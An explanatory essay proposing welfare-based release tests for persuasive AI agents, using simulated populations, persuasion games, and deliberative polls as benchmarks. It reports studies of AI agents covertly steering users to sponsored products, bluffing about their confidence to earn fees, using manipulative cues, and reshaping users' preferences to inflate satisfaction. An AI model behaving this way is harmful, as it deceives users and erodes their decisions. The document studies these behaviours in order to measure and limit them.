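# Welfare thresholds in simulated populations as release tests for persuasive AI agents

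## What a welfare gate is

A welfare gate is a proposed pass/fail rule for the release of persuasive AI agents, which are AI systems whose messages change what people believe or choose, whether or not anyone designed them to. The developer runs the agent on a simulated population, made up of artificial people who stand in for real users. The developer may not release the agent if these people end up more than a fixed amount worse off than they do under a comparison condition, called the baseline. The artificial people are usually language models (the systems behind chatbots) playing personas, though some are models that researchers have fitted to human data.

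Before releasing a new sales agent for a retailer, a developer has it talk to 1,000 simulated buyers, each with a budget and a dollar value for every product in the shop. Another 1,000 buyers of the same kind talk to an honest agent, which describes the products accurately and doesn't push any of them. A buyer's gain is the value of the purchase to that buyer minus the price. Suppose buyers gain $10.00 on average with the honest agent and $9.70 with the sales agent. Under a welfare gate, the sales agent's release depends on that 30-cent gap.

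In symbols, let *D* be the welfare difference:

*D* = average welfare with the agent − average welfare under the baseline

A negative *D* means harm. Let *T* be the tolerance, the largest loss the rule accepts. Then:

Release if the data show that *D* > −*T*. Otherwise block.

This rule is a non-inferiority test, meaning that an agent is presumed to cause unacceptable harm until the data rule it out. Suppose the tolerance is 50 cents. The estimated loss of 30 cents is within it, but the estimate comes from only 1,000 conversations on each side. If buyers' gains have a standard deviation of $4, the standard error of *D* is 4 × √(2/1,000), or about 18 cents, and the one-sided 95% confidence limit is about 29 cents below the estimate, at −$0.59. A loss larger than the tolerance is still compatible with the data, so the rule blocks the agent. With 10,000 buyers on each side and the same estimate,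 the limit would rise to about −$0.39 and the agent would pass.

A welfare gate is stricter than the usual practice of treating a change as harmless when a test finds no significant effect. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulates a car-rental market in which half of the renters receive an AI assistant, and checks whether the other renters pay more as a result. Their spending rose by about $0.40 a day, with a confidence interval from −$0.60 to +$1.30, which the study reports as no detectable burden. A gate with a tolerance of $1 a day would block the assistant, because the interval includes increases above $1.

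### The five parts

The rule has five parts: the agent, the population, the baseline, the welfare measure and the tolerance. Someone has to choose each one, and a different choice can turn a pass into a block.

The agent is the model together with its instructions. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book through a search engine or through a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of participants picked one. The share was 61.2% when the chatbot was instructed to persuade, and 40.7% when it was instructed to persuade without being noticed. The same models were used throughout, so a test result for a model without its instructions would have meant little.

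The population includes more than the people who talk to the agent. In Huang and Xiao's market, renters with an assistant that could act for them saved $13.70 a day when the simulated sellers kept their prices and fees fixed, but only $8.70 when the sellers could respond. A developer who leaves sellers out of the simulation, or holds their prices and fees fixed, gets a more favorable *D*.

The baseline is probably the hardest part to defend. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss a definition on which an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. They point out that "without it" is unclear. For a recommender system, it could mean random recommendations, a competitor's system or no platform at all. For the sales agent, the baseline could be no agent, an honest agent or the version already on the market.

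*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft simulation in which AI assistants ordered on behalf of up to 100 simulated customers from up to 300 simulated businesses. Under realistic search, assistants running on the stronger commercial models left customers better off than a rule that picks the cheapest business with the right menu items, but not better off than a random pick among businesses that met all of the customer's requirements. *D* would therefore be positive against the first baseline but not the second.

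Their welfare measure counts a purchase that meets all of a customer's requirements as a gain of its value minus its price, and any other purchase as a loss of the price. In most real settings, the evaluator isn't given this value. Finally, the tolerance is a judgement about how much loss is acceptable. The developer or regulator has to set it before the test, because anyone who sets it afterwards can choose whether the agent passes.

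### Persuasion, manipulation and outcomes

Much of the research on harmful AI persuasion starts from the message instead. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, call persuasion rational when it relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative when it exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Manipulation causes "process harm" by subverting a person's reasoning, whatever they go on to do. Either kind of persuasion can cause "outcome harm", which comes from the result.

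A test built on this distinction has to classify each message as one or the other, but El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites solid health evidence and also shames the client's body. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, add the selective use of facts to support a case, which is also common in ordinary selling. Philosophers have not settled where the boundary lies, and some doubt that a sharp one exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the main accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and gives counterexamples to the simple versions. For instance, if manipulation is hidden influence, then nagging and guilt trips don't qualify, because the target will almost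 certainly notice them.

With a welfare gate, nobody has to decide whether a message such as "only three left in stock" is useful information or a pressure tactic. If buyers who hear it make worse purchases, *D* falls.

A drawback of this is that honest influence can count as harm. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who accepts good arguments for giving a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. They also note that advice to track calories may help one person and hurt another who is already underweight. In a large population, isolated bad luck mostly averages out. But if an honest argument is wrong for a sizeable group, the average drops, and the gate may block an agent that never misled anybody. One could argue that this is the right result, since those people are worse off. The problem is smaller if the baseline is an honest agent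 that makes the same argument, because the loss then appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. If the baseline is no agent, the loss counts in full.

A welfare gate can also make the reverse error and pass manipulation that does no measurable damage, such as an agent frightening people into buying a smoke alarm they needed anyway. Anyone who objects to the frightening itself needs a separate rule against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few if any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target.

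El-Sayed and colleagues prefer to focus on process harm, the manipulation itself, rather than on its outcomes. They argue that people agree more widely that manipulation is bad than that a given outcome is bad, and that outcomes have too many causes to target easily. They also expect process harm to lead to outcome harm, because a manipulated person is less able to choose well. If it did so reliably, developers could count manipulative messages instead of measuring welfare, which would take much less work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team at Google DeepMind, casts doubt on this shortcut. In conversations about public policy, a model used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to and in 8.8% when given only a covert goal, yet the two versions did not differ significantly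 in their effect on participants. The experiment measured changed beliefs and actions, not losses, so the link to welfare could still exist, but a developer can't assume that it does.

### Where the gate sits among other tests

Anna Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute, arranges tests of AI influence as a ladder of five steps, in rising order of complexity and cost:

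1. Refusal benchmarks check whether a model complies when it should decline to influence someone.
2. Automated conversations pit the model against a simulated user over several turns.
3. In red teaming, experts try to draw bad behaviour out of the model.
4. Usage monitoring analyses chat logs after release.
5. Randomised controlled trials (RCTs) put real people in conversation with the model under controlled conditions.

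Counting manipulative attempts is a way of scoring transcripts, and evaluators can apply it at any step that produces conversations.

Gausen says the first two steps are the most common because developers can run them regularly. But they measure only the model's side of the exchange, and how far an argument moves someone depends on who they are, what they already thought, how long the exchange lasts and where it takes place. Gausen's team therefore treats RCTs as the gold standard for measuring effects on people, and has run them with nearly 100,000 participants, 77,000 of them in a single study of persuasion.

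A welfare gate does not fit neatly on this ladder. Its method belongs to the second step, since no human takes part, but it is used to draw conclusions about what happens to people, the kind of conclusion Gausen reserves for the fifth. If simulated buyers resist a sales pitch that real buyers fall for, the gate will produce a precise but wrong *D*.

Welfare gates use simulated people instead of human trials partly because of cost, and partly because researchers cannot ethically ruin people to see whether an agent would. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes in their human experiments low because inducing real harm would be indefensible. A simulation can include severe losses, such as a pensioner losing all their money. A gate would therefore often be most valuable where human trials can provide the least evidence, but in those cases the simulation is also hard to check against real behaviour.

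The length of the simulation also matters. In one of the trials Gausen describes, 3,500 people talked for a month with AI systems that tried, to varying degrees, to form a personal relationship with them. Participants' mood improved immediately, so a gate that measured mood after one conversation would have recorded a gain. But emotional conversations brought no lasting psychological or social benefit, and people sought more of the companionship while enjoying it less.

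### Capability thresholds and welfare thresholds

AI companies that set limits on persuasion have mostly defined them in terms of capability. Google DeepMind's safety framework includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes this threshold as tracking models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Although the definition includes severe harm, the accompanying experiments measure changes in beliefs and behaviour. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance task, the model argued for either a safe fund or a risky one, and moving a participant towards the assigned fund counted as success in both cases.

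A capability threshold concerns whether an agent *could* change what people believe or do, whereas a welfare threshold concerns whether people are worse off after it has. A far more persuasive agent can therefore pass a welfare threshold that a less persuasive one fails. Let *p* be the share of people whose choice the agent changes and *L* the average loss to each of them. If nobody else is affected, the average change in welfare across everyone is *D* = −*p* × *L*. An agent that changes the choices of 40% of buyers at a cost of 50 cents each gives *D* = −$0.20, and one that changes the choices of 2% at a cost of $30 each gives *D* = −$0.60. If the tolerance is 50 cents and there is enough data to estimate both values precisely, the first agent passes and the second fails.

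The e-book experiment looks like a real example of high *p* and low *L*. Active persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 22.4%, under ordinary search, to 61.2%. Most participants did not notice the steering. Salvi and colleagues then offered each participant a dollar in place of the book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book across the five conditions, and no two conditions differed significantly. The agent is alarming by a capability threshold but had no detectable effect on this welfare measure.

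The experiment does not show that such an agent is safe. The researchers chose which books to promote at random, so the promoted books were on average as good as the rest, whereas a real seller has reason to promote whatever has the highest margin. With roughly 400 people in each condition, the comparison could also have missed a drop of several percentage points in the share who kept their book. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, that share fell by about 5 points in the persuasion conditions and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points under search. The data cannot settle whether buyers' answers before or after the disclosure reflect their welfare.

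A welfare gate can't fully replace capability thresholds. A gate tests one agent with one set of instructions, so the result reveals little about what the same model would do for a fraudster who rewrites them. The DeepMind threshold addresses that case.

### Which parts exist

Most parts of a welfare gate are already in use or published. *Magentic Marketplace* has a simulated population, a welfare measure and several baselines, and also tests how fake credentials, invented reviews and other manipulation by businesses distort the outcome. Huang and Xiao compare the same simulated people in a market with and without AI assistants, and *GLEE* (2024) offers two-player persuasion games with payoffs. None of the three includes a release rule.

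Release rules also exist, but they test for things other than welfare. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a "simulation gate" that approves a business agent if it passes at least 95% of its simulated tests, sends it to a human reviewer if it passes between 80% and 95%, and blocks it below 80%. The software that runs the agents enforces the verdict, so application code can't bypass it. The pass rate doesn't measure whether the people talking to the agent gained or lost.

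*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes a readiness score with "hard blocks", such as a critical safety failure, that stop a release however good the overall score is. Its reason is that an average can hide a defect nobody should accept, which also applies to welfare gates. If 990 buyers gain $1 each and ten lose $90 each, the average is a gain of 9 cents, so an agent that badly hurt ten people could pass a gate based on that average.

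The complete gate is a proposal. No developer or regulator appears to have combined these pieces into a rule that blocks the release of a persuasive agent when a simulated population ends up worse off.

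## Measuring welfare in a simulated population

Welfare is easiest to measure in a game, because the researcher decides in advance what everything is worth. The standard game for persuasion has a seller who knows whether a product is any good and a buyer who doesn't. One round goes as follows:

1. Chance makes the product good with probability *p* and bad otherwise. Both players know *p*.
2. The seller sees the quality and sends the buyer a message, which may or may not recommend the product.
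3. The buyer decides whether to pay the fixed price *c*, knowing only *p*, the message and what happened in earlier rounds.
4. A good product is worth *v* to the buyer, which is more than *c*, and a bad one is worth nothing. A purchase therefore gains the buyer *v* − *c* or loses them *c*. The seller earns *c* from any sale.
5. The buyer finds out how good the product was, and the next round begins.

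The seller earns as much from a bad product as from a good one. Its only reason to be honest is that a buyer who notices the lies may stop buying.

### Efficiency, fairness and self-gain

*GLEE*, a study from the Technion in Israel, runs this game for 20 rounds at a time, alongside games of bargaining and price negotiation. Thirteen language models played one another in more than 80,000 games, about 13,000 of them persuasion games. *GLEE* varied *p* from 1/3 to 0.8, *v* from 1.2 to 4 times the price, and whether the seller could write freely or only say yes or no.

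Suppose a game has *N* rounds and the product is good in *n* of them. The buyer buys *k* of the good products and turns down *r* of the bad ones. The framework then defines three measures:

- Efficiency is *k*/*n*, the share of good products that the buyer buys.
- Fairness is *r*/(*N* − *n*), the share of bad products that the buyer turns down.
- Self-gain is a player's own payoff. For the buyer, this comes to *k*(*v* − *c*) − (*N* − *n* − *r*)*c*. For the seller, it is *c* times the number of sales.

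Only the buyer's self-gain measures receiver surplus, which is what the persuaded person gains from their choices after paying for them. The names of the other two measures, efficiency and fairness, are easy to misread. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, reuse the same data but label efficiency "welfare" and describe fairness as consumer protection against deception. A developer who took "welfare" literally would build a release test that ignores who gets the money.

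The relation between the measures is simple. Write *E* for efficiency and *F* for fairness. Then, on average per round:

Buyer's surplus = *p*(*v* − *c*)*E* − (1 − *p*)*c*(1 − *F*)

Total surplus = *pvE*

The price cancels out of the second formula because it only moves money from the buyer to the seller. For the same reason, the formula doesn't measure fairness, since a buyer who pays for a worthless product loses exactly what the seller gains. If products cost nothing to make, efficiency is the share of the possible total gain that the two players obtain together, however they divide it.

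The first formula also shows that a point of efficiency and a point of fairness can be worth very different amounts to the buyer. In *GLEE*, when buyers planned over the whole game and sellers knew what a good product was worth to the buyer, letting the seller write free text instead of a bare yes or no lowered efficiency by 13.6 percentage points and fairness by 12.7. At the framework's default values, *p* = 0.5 and *v* = 1.25 times the price, the two drops together would cost the buyer about 8% of the price per round, and nearly four-fifths of that would come from the drop in fairness.

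### A worked example

Let *p* = 0.5 and *c* = $1, and suppose that products cost nothing to make. The table gives the average result per round.

| Value of a good product | What the seller and buyer do | Buyer | Seller | Total | Efficiency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | Honest advice, buyer follows it | $1.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 | 1 | 1 |
| $3 | Seller recommends everything, buyer buys everything | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.50 | 1 | 0 |
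| $3 | No agent, buyer buys everything | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.50 | 1 | 0 |
| $1.50 | Honest advice, buyer follows it | $0.25 | $0.50 | $0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| $1.50 | Seller recommends everything, buyer keeps trusting | −$0.25 | $1.00 | $0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| $1.50 | Seller recommends everything, buyer stops buying | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0 | 1 |
| $1.50 | Seller recommends half of the bad products, buyer follows | $0 | $0.75 | $0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
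| $1.50 | No agent, buyer buys nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0 | 1 |

When *v* = $3 and the advice is honest, the buyer buys in half of the rounds and gains $2 each time, or $1.00 per round. If the seller recommends everything and the buyer follows the advice, the buyer pays $1 every round for something worth $1.50 on average, and gains $0.50. The seller's income doubles and the total stays at $1.50, so the seller passes a gate on efficiency. With honest advice as the baseline, *D* = −$0.50, so the seller fails a gate on receiver surplus at any tolerance of 50 cents or less.

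With *v* = $1.50, a buyer who keeps trusting the seller loses $0.25 per round. If the buyer stops buying, they lose nothing, but the buyer and seller together miss out on the whole $0.75 surplus.

Would a sensible buyer go on buying from a seller who recommends everything? Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, give the condition:

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (*v*/*c* − 1) ≥ 1

The first factor is the odds that the product is good. The second is the gain from a good product divided by the loss from a bad one. Buying everything makes sense when the two multiplied together are at least 1, which is equivalent to *pv* ≥ *c*. The result is 2 when *v* = $3, so buying everything makes sense, and 0.5 when *v* = $1.50, so it doesn't. When the result is below 1, it is the largest share of bad products that a seller can recommend before a buyer who knows the seller's habits does better by not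 buying. At 0.5, the seller can lie about half of the bad products. The buyer still buys but gains nothing, the seller takes the entire $0.75, and efficiency is perfect. However, real opponents in Galat and Rizoiu's experiment followed recommendations less readily than the theory predicts.

When honest advice is the baseline, an efficiency gate blocks only one of the dishonest sellers in the table, the one whose buyers stop buying. It passes the seller whose buyers keep trusting it, even though they lose 50 cents compared with honest advice and the buyers who stop lose only 25. A dishonest agent therefore does better on this gate when the simulated population is more gullible. A fairness gate has the opposite fault, because a buyer who refuses everything gets a perfect score.

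The results also depend on the length of the test. Suppose that with *v* = $1.50, the buyer trusts the seller for five rounds and then stops. After five rounds, efficiency is 1 and the buyer has lost 50 cents per round compared with honest advice. After 20 rounds, efficiency has fallen to 0.25 and the average loss to about 31 cents per round.

The assumption that products are free to make also matters. If each one cost 40 cents, then at *v* = $3 recommending everything would lower the total surplus from $1.30 to $1.10, because half of the output would be waste. The ratio *k*/*n* would stay at 1 despite this loss, since it only counts good products.

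The $3 case has come up in practice. In August 2026, developers entered agents in a contest built on the framework, announced in ACL's *GLEE Competition*. The contest ranks an agent by its own payoff, expressed as a percentile of what other players earned in the same role and setting. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, describe an entry that played 117,280 games and did best at persuasion. Its seller recommends every product whenever *pv* > *c*, the strategy that costs the buyer 50 cents per round in the example. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, collected 298,357 games on the same platform and also judge their agents by this percentile.

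This score is reasonable for a contest, but it couldn't be used as a release test. It leaves out what the other player got, and it is relative, so if every seller became more deceptive, a deceptive seller would rank as average. Srivastava and Aqlan note that the pool of opponents keeps changing, which makes fixed targets outdated. However, the platform logs every purchase, so it should be straightforward to compute the buyer's surplus from the same games.

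### Choosing the baseline

So far, the comparison has mostly been with honest advice. If the baseline is instead no agent at all, the seller who recommends everything at *v* = $3 looks harmless, because an uninformed buyer would also buy every time and gain the same $0.50, so *D* = 0.

A buyer who knows how the seller behaves can always ignore the messages and do whatever they would have done alone, so on average they never end up worse off than with no agent. A gate that combines a no-agent baseline with perfectly rational simulated buyers will therefore detect no harm from any seller in this game, however dishonest. It can detect harm only if some of the simulated buyers trust the seller more than they should. With *v* = $1.50, the trusting buyer loses $0.25 compared with having no agent, half of the loss compared with honest advice.

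A regulator can compare the agent with no agent to learn whether people would be better off without the product, or with an honest agent to learn how much of the possible benefit the seller keeps from the buyer. The honest baseline seems the better default for a persuasive agent, since the concern is the effect of the persuasion, and an agent can give much worse advice than an honest one while still being slightly better than nothing. But someone has to build the honest agent, which is trivial in a game where the seller knows the quality and much harder for, say, a pension adviser. The honest baseline also holds the AI to a standard that many human salespeople would fail.

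Developers may prefer to compare a new version with the one already on the market, because both exist and nobody has to argue about what honesty means. But small losses add up over successive releases. At *v* = $3, each additional 10% of bad products that the seller recommends costs the buyer 5 cents per round. With a tolerance of 6 cents, ten releases could take the seller from complete honesty to recommending every product, and each would pass. Comparing each release with an honest baseline, or a fixed early version, would prevent this.

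A human seller is another natural baseline, at least where an AI is about to replace one. The evaluator then also has to decide whether people know which one they are dealing with. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) had people play five classic economic games with a partner whose decisions ChatGPT sometimes made. The games tested things like trust and cooperation, not persuasion. On the study's welfare index, decisions scored 0.69 when participants knew the partner was a human and 0.65 when they knew it was the AI. When participants couldn't tell, the score was 0.71, which did not differ significantly from the human condition.

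People's reaction to the label can thus lower welfare whatever the agent does. If the simulated buyers know they are talking to an AI but believe the baseline seller is human, *D* will mix the effect of disclosure with the effect of persuasion. To isolate persuasion, an evaluator could tell buyers the same thing about the seller in both conditions. If the question is what happens when a shop replaces its staff with an AI, the effect of disclosure belongs in *D*.

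Dvorak and colleagues' index also shows how easily a value judgement can enter a welfare measure. In one of the games, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. The index counts greater willingness to reject low offers as good for welfare, on the grounds that it upholds a norm of fairness in the long run, even though each rejection destroys money. The researchers acknowledge that this choice is debatable and report that their results get stronger with the opposite one. A gate would need the same kind of check if its welfare measure combined several things.

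### Loss as a share of what honest advice offers

An evaluator can use both the honest baseline and the no-agent baseline. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) does this for an AI agent that tells a user how confident it is of completing a task. The user can do the task herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay the agent a fee that burdens her less than the effort would, though the agent may fail. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and has a reason to overstate it because it collects the fee even if it fails.

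The paper proves that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium of the two-round game. If users believed every confident report, they would blame a failure on bad luck, and an agent could bluff without harming its reputation. The researchers then had a language model play the agent and told the model its true chance of success on each task. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

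To turn this into welfare, they calculate a user's average payoff, *W*, under different conditions and define:

Loss = 100 × (*W*<sub>honest</sub> − *W*<sub>user</sub>) / (*W*<sub>honest</sub> − *W*<sub>no agent</sub>)

A loss of 0 means that the user does as well as she would with an honest agent, and a loss of 100 means that she does only as well as she would with no agent. Above 100, she would be better off without the agent. A naive user, who takes the agent's reports at face value, loses 68% of the benefit an honest agent would have given her.

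The paper splits this loss by comparing the naive user with a sophisticated one, who knows how often the agent bluffs and responds in the best possible way:

*W*<sub>honest</sub> − *W*<sub>naive</sub> = (*W*<sub>honest</sub> − *W*<sub>sophisticated</sub>) + (*W*<sub>sophisticated</sub> − *W*<sub>naive</sub>)

The first bracket is destroyed information, which even the cleverest user can't recover because the report no longer separates easy tasks from hard ones. The second bracket is exploitation, which a better-informed user could avoid. Destroyed information makes up about 48 of the 68 points, or 71%. That share rises from 59% when users have little trust in the agent's honesty to 95% when they have a lot.

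The same calculation applies to the seller and the buyer. At *v* = $3, recommending everything causes a loss of 100, all from destroyed information, because a recommendation that never varies is useless to everyone. At *v* = $1.50, the trusting buyer's loss is 200. Half comes from destroyed information and half from exploitation, since a buyer who realized that the seller recommends everything would stop buying and break even instead of losing 25 cents.

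The split affects how a developer can respond when an agent fails a gate. Warning users about the agent can reduce exploitation, but only changing the agent can restore destroyed information. The split also means a gate has to specify how sophisticated its simulated people are. For the same agent, Arghal and colleagues' figures imply a loss of about 68 with naive users and about 48 with sophisticated ones.

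Ability can partly make up for dishonesty. When every agent maximizes its fees, the naive user's loss falls from 562% to 36% as the share of highly able agents rises from 0 to 1. At a share of 0.64, she does as well as she would by doing everything herself. Above that share, the agents would pass a gate with a no-agent baseline and a small tolerance, although they would still withhold much of the benefit when compared with an honest baseline.

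Figures like 562% also point to a weakness of the formula. Because it divides by the benefit of honest advice, the result becomes very large when that benefit is small. In the seller game, a trusting buyer loses 50 cents per round compared with honest advice, whatever *v* is, but the normalised loss is 100% at *v* = $3, 200% at *v* = $1.50 and 1,000% at *v* = $1.10. A tolerance set only as a percentage would be strictest where honest advice helps least, so it makes sense to report the loss in money as well.

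These welfare figures assume an idealised user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Personas played by a language model, and especially real people, might trust the agent more or less than she does. The bluffing, however, extends beyond the abstract game. When the model judged its own chances on multiple-choice maths questions, the game's incentives doubled the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. Under those incentives, 74.0% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right, compared with 86.8% when the researchers simply asked how confident it was.

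### When the agent changes what people want

In all of these games, the researcher sets the payoffs and the agent can't change them. Political opinions, health beliefs and attachment to a chatbot have no such payoffs, so the obvious substitute is to ask people whether they are satisfied.

This can go wrong even if the agent changes only beliefs. Someone whom a chatbot has falsely reassured about a lump may give the conversation the highest rating. In this case, the evaluator can still use the person's prior preferences as a standard instead, because the person wanted to stay healthy before the conversation and still wants to afterwards. The evaluator can ask whether the advice served that aim, and medical evidence can supply the missing payoff.

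The deeper problem arises when the agent changes the preferences people use to judge it. In the earlier example, the seller recommends everything to a trusting buyer at *v* = $1.50, and the buyer loses 25 cents per round. If the sales talk also convinces the buyer that a good product is worth $3 to them, they make the same purchases at the same price but report a gain of 50 cents per round. *D* would then compare numbers measured on different scales.

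Attachment is probably the clearest case. Imagine someone who rates an evening with friends at 6 out of 10 and an evening with a companion chatbot at 4. After some months with the chatbot, they rate evenings with friends at 3 and evenings with the chatbot at 8, and they have mostly stopped seeing their friends. Without the chatbot, they would still be seeing their friends and rating those evenings at 6. There are at least three ways to calculate the welfare difference:

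- By stated satisfaction, it is 8 − 6 = +2.
- By the preferences the person had before, it is 4 − 6 = −2.
- By the preferences they have now, applied to both lives, it is 8 − 3 = +5.

A gate based on either satisfaction or current preferences would pass this agent. The agent can get this result just by changing how the person rates the evenings, without making them any better, and learning from satisfaction scores gives it an incentive to do so.

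The agent can't influence prior preferences, because people form them before they meet it, but a gate that always used them would also block changes that seem beneficial. Suppose the chatbot were a running coach, and the evenings with friends were evenings on the sofa. Someone who used to rate running at 4 and now rates it at 8 has the same numbers as the chatbot's user, and most people would say the coach did them some good. The gate would block the coach, along with any teacher who gives a student a taste for something new.

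Since the ratings are identical in the two stories, no formula that uses only the ratings can distinguish them. The evaluator has to look at how the change came about, for instance whether the agent gave the person new experience and accurate information or made them feel guilty for logging off. A welfare gate was supposed to avoid this question about process, and it does when preferences don't change, but the question seems unavoidable when the agent can change them.

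A compromise is to ask people later, once they know more and have had some time away from the agent. This judges welfare by their informed preferences, which allows for real changes of mind but discounts those people abandon once they learn the facts. Salvi and colleagues did something similar when they revealed which e-books were promoted, and the month-long companionship trial illustrates why the time away matters.

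However, somebody has to choose which facts to provide and how long to wait. And if the agent has changed what a person cares about, new facts may not reverse that.

The evaluator can get around this by copying a simulated person before they meet the agent, giving the copy the relevant facts, and having it compare the two lives, which is impossible with a real person. But if the simulated person is a language model playing a persona, the verdict is only that model's judgment of how such a person ought to live, and the evaluator has no payoff to check it against.

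### Deliberative polls as a standard

Deliberative polls provide a standard for politics that doesn't depend on the individual's own before-and-after ratings. In these polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the resulting shifts in opinion as a yardstick for AI. If talking to a model moves people in the same direction as deliberation does, the paper takes this as initial evidence that the model's influence is good. People who disagree about the right policy can still agree that the procedure is fair.

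The study measured the views of 4,088 Americans on policy proposals, 65 in all, before and after they talked to one of six leading models. A quarter of the participants, the control group, talked about travel instead of policy. Earlier deliberative polls had covered the same proposals. Across the proposals, the average shifts in views after talking to a model about the topic were positively associated with the shifts in the polls, for both general political questions (*p* = 0.02) and questions about AI policy (*p* = 0.01). (Here *p* is the significance level, not the *p* of the game.) The control group showed no such association.

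Participants in the study also rated some of the six models as clearly more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others, with GPT-5 near the bottom on most of these measures. But after correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant differences in how the models changed people's views. A release test based on satisfaction ratings would therefore have ranked the models but given little information about their influence.

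The benchmark is not yet a pass/fail rule. An association shows that shifts tend to go in the same direction, but it gives little information about their size. Suppose average support for a proposal starts at 5.0 on a scale of 0 to 10 and deliberation moves it to 6.0. If an honest agent moves it to 5.4 and a persuasive agent moves it to 7.5, both move it in the same direction as deliberation. But the honest agent leaves average support 0.6 from the deliberated view, and the persuasive agent leaves it 1.5 away. A gate could use this distance as its welfare measure, with a larger distance meaning lower welfare. The welfare difference between the persuasive agent and the honest one would then be −0.9.

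An average over many proposals can also hide a strong push on a single one. This matters in practice because 34 of the 65 proposals are about how chatbots should behave, and the companies that make the models have a stake in that. Hewitt and colleagues are especially worried about divergences that materially benefit the model's maker, and they recommend investigating large divergences one at a time.

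Deliberation in the polls also narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on the same scale, while the AI conversations left it about the same. The researchers suggest that models' replies may flatter users' existing views more than a human opponent's would, though they didn't test this. If part of the value of deliberation is that it brings opponents closer together, a gate that compares only overall average opinions won't measure that benefit.

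Hewitt and colleagues list further limits. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is entirely neutral. The standard comes from Western liberal democracy, and all of the data come from the United States. Polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration and other issues because the relevant facts had changed in the few years since the last poll. A model might also have a better influence than the poll did, for example by supplying a fact that the briefing left out, and a gate would then wrongly penalize it. They advise against training models to match the polls.

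A welfare gate has the further problem that opinion isn't the same as welfare. A voter who changes their mind about tax reform bears only a tiny part of the consequences, and most of the gain or loss falls on people who never spoke to the agent. Closeness to a deliberated opinion is therefore at best a proxy for welfare, and it can only be measured where somebody has run a poll. The four polls in the benchmark deal with public policy, so a gate for a companion chatbot would have to rely on prior or informed preferences, which have the problems described above.

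## Setting the tolerance and writing the rule

Once a developer has picked a welfare measure and a baseline, they still have to set the largest loss the gate will allow. In the seller game with *v* = $3 and an honest baseline, a tolerance of 60 cents passes the seller that recommends everything, given enough data, and a tolerance of 40 cents blocks it. The game doesn't show which tolerance is right, but there are at least four ways to choose one.

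### A fraction of the benefit

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. If an effective treatment for a deadly disease already exists, researchers can't ethically give some patients a placebo. Instead, they run a non-inferiority test with the existing drug as the baseline. The tolerance in such a test is called the margin. In the United States, the drug regulator's advice on this is in FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), which uses two margins:

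- M1 is the whole effect of the existing drug compared with a placebo, according to earlier trials. A new drug that loses all of it doesn't work.
- M2 is the largest loss that is clinically acceptable. It can't be larger than M1 and is usually a fraction of it.

One of FDA's examples is reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Earlier placebo-controlled trials of an older drug, streptokinase, together showed that it lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1 points. The cautious figure of 2.1 became M1. M2 was 1.05 points, based on the clinical judgement that a new drug should keep at least half of this benefit. A new trial compared reteplase with streptokinase and ruled out an increase in the death rate of 1.05 points, and FDA approved the drug.

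In a welfare gate with an honest baseline, M1 is the benefit of honest advice over no agent. At *v* = $3, M1 is 50 cents per round, so a tolerance of half M1 is 25 cents. The gate would then block the seller who recommends everything but pass one who recommends nearly half of the bad products.

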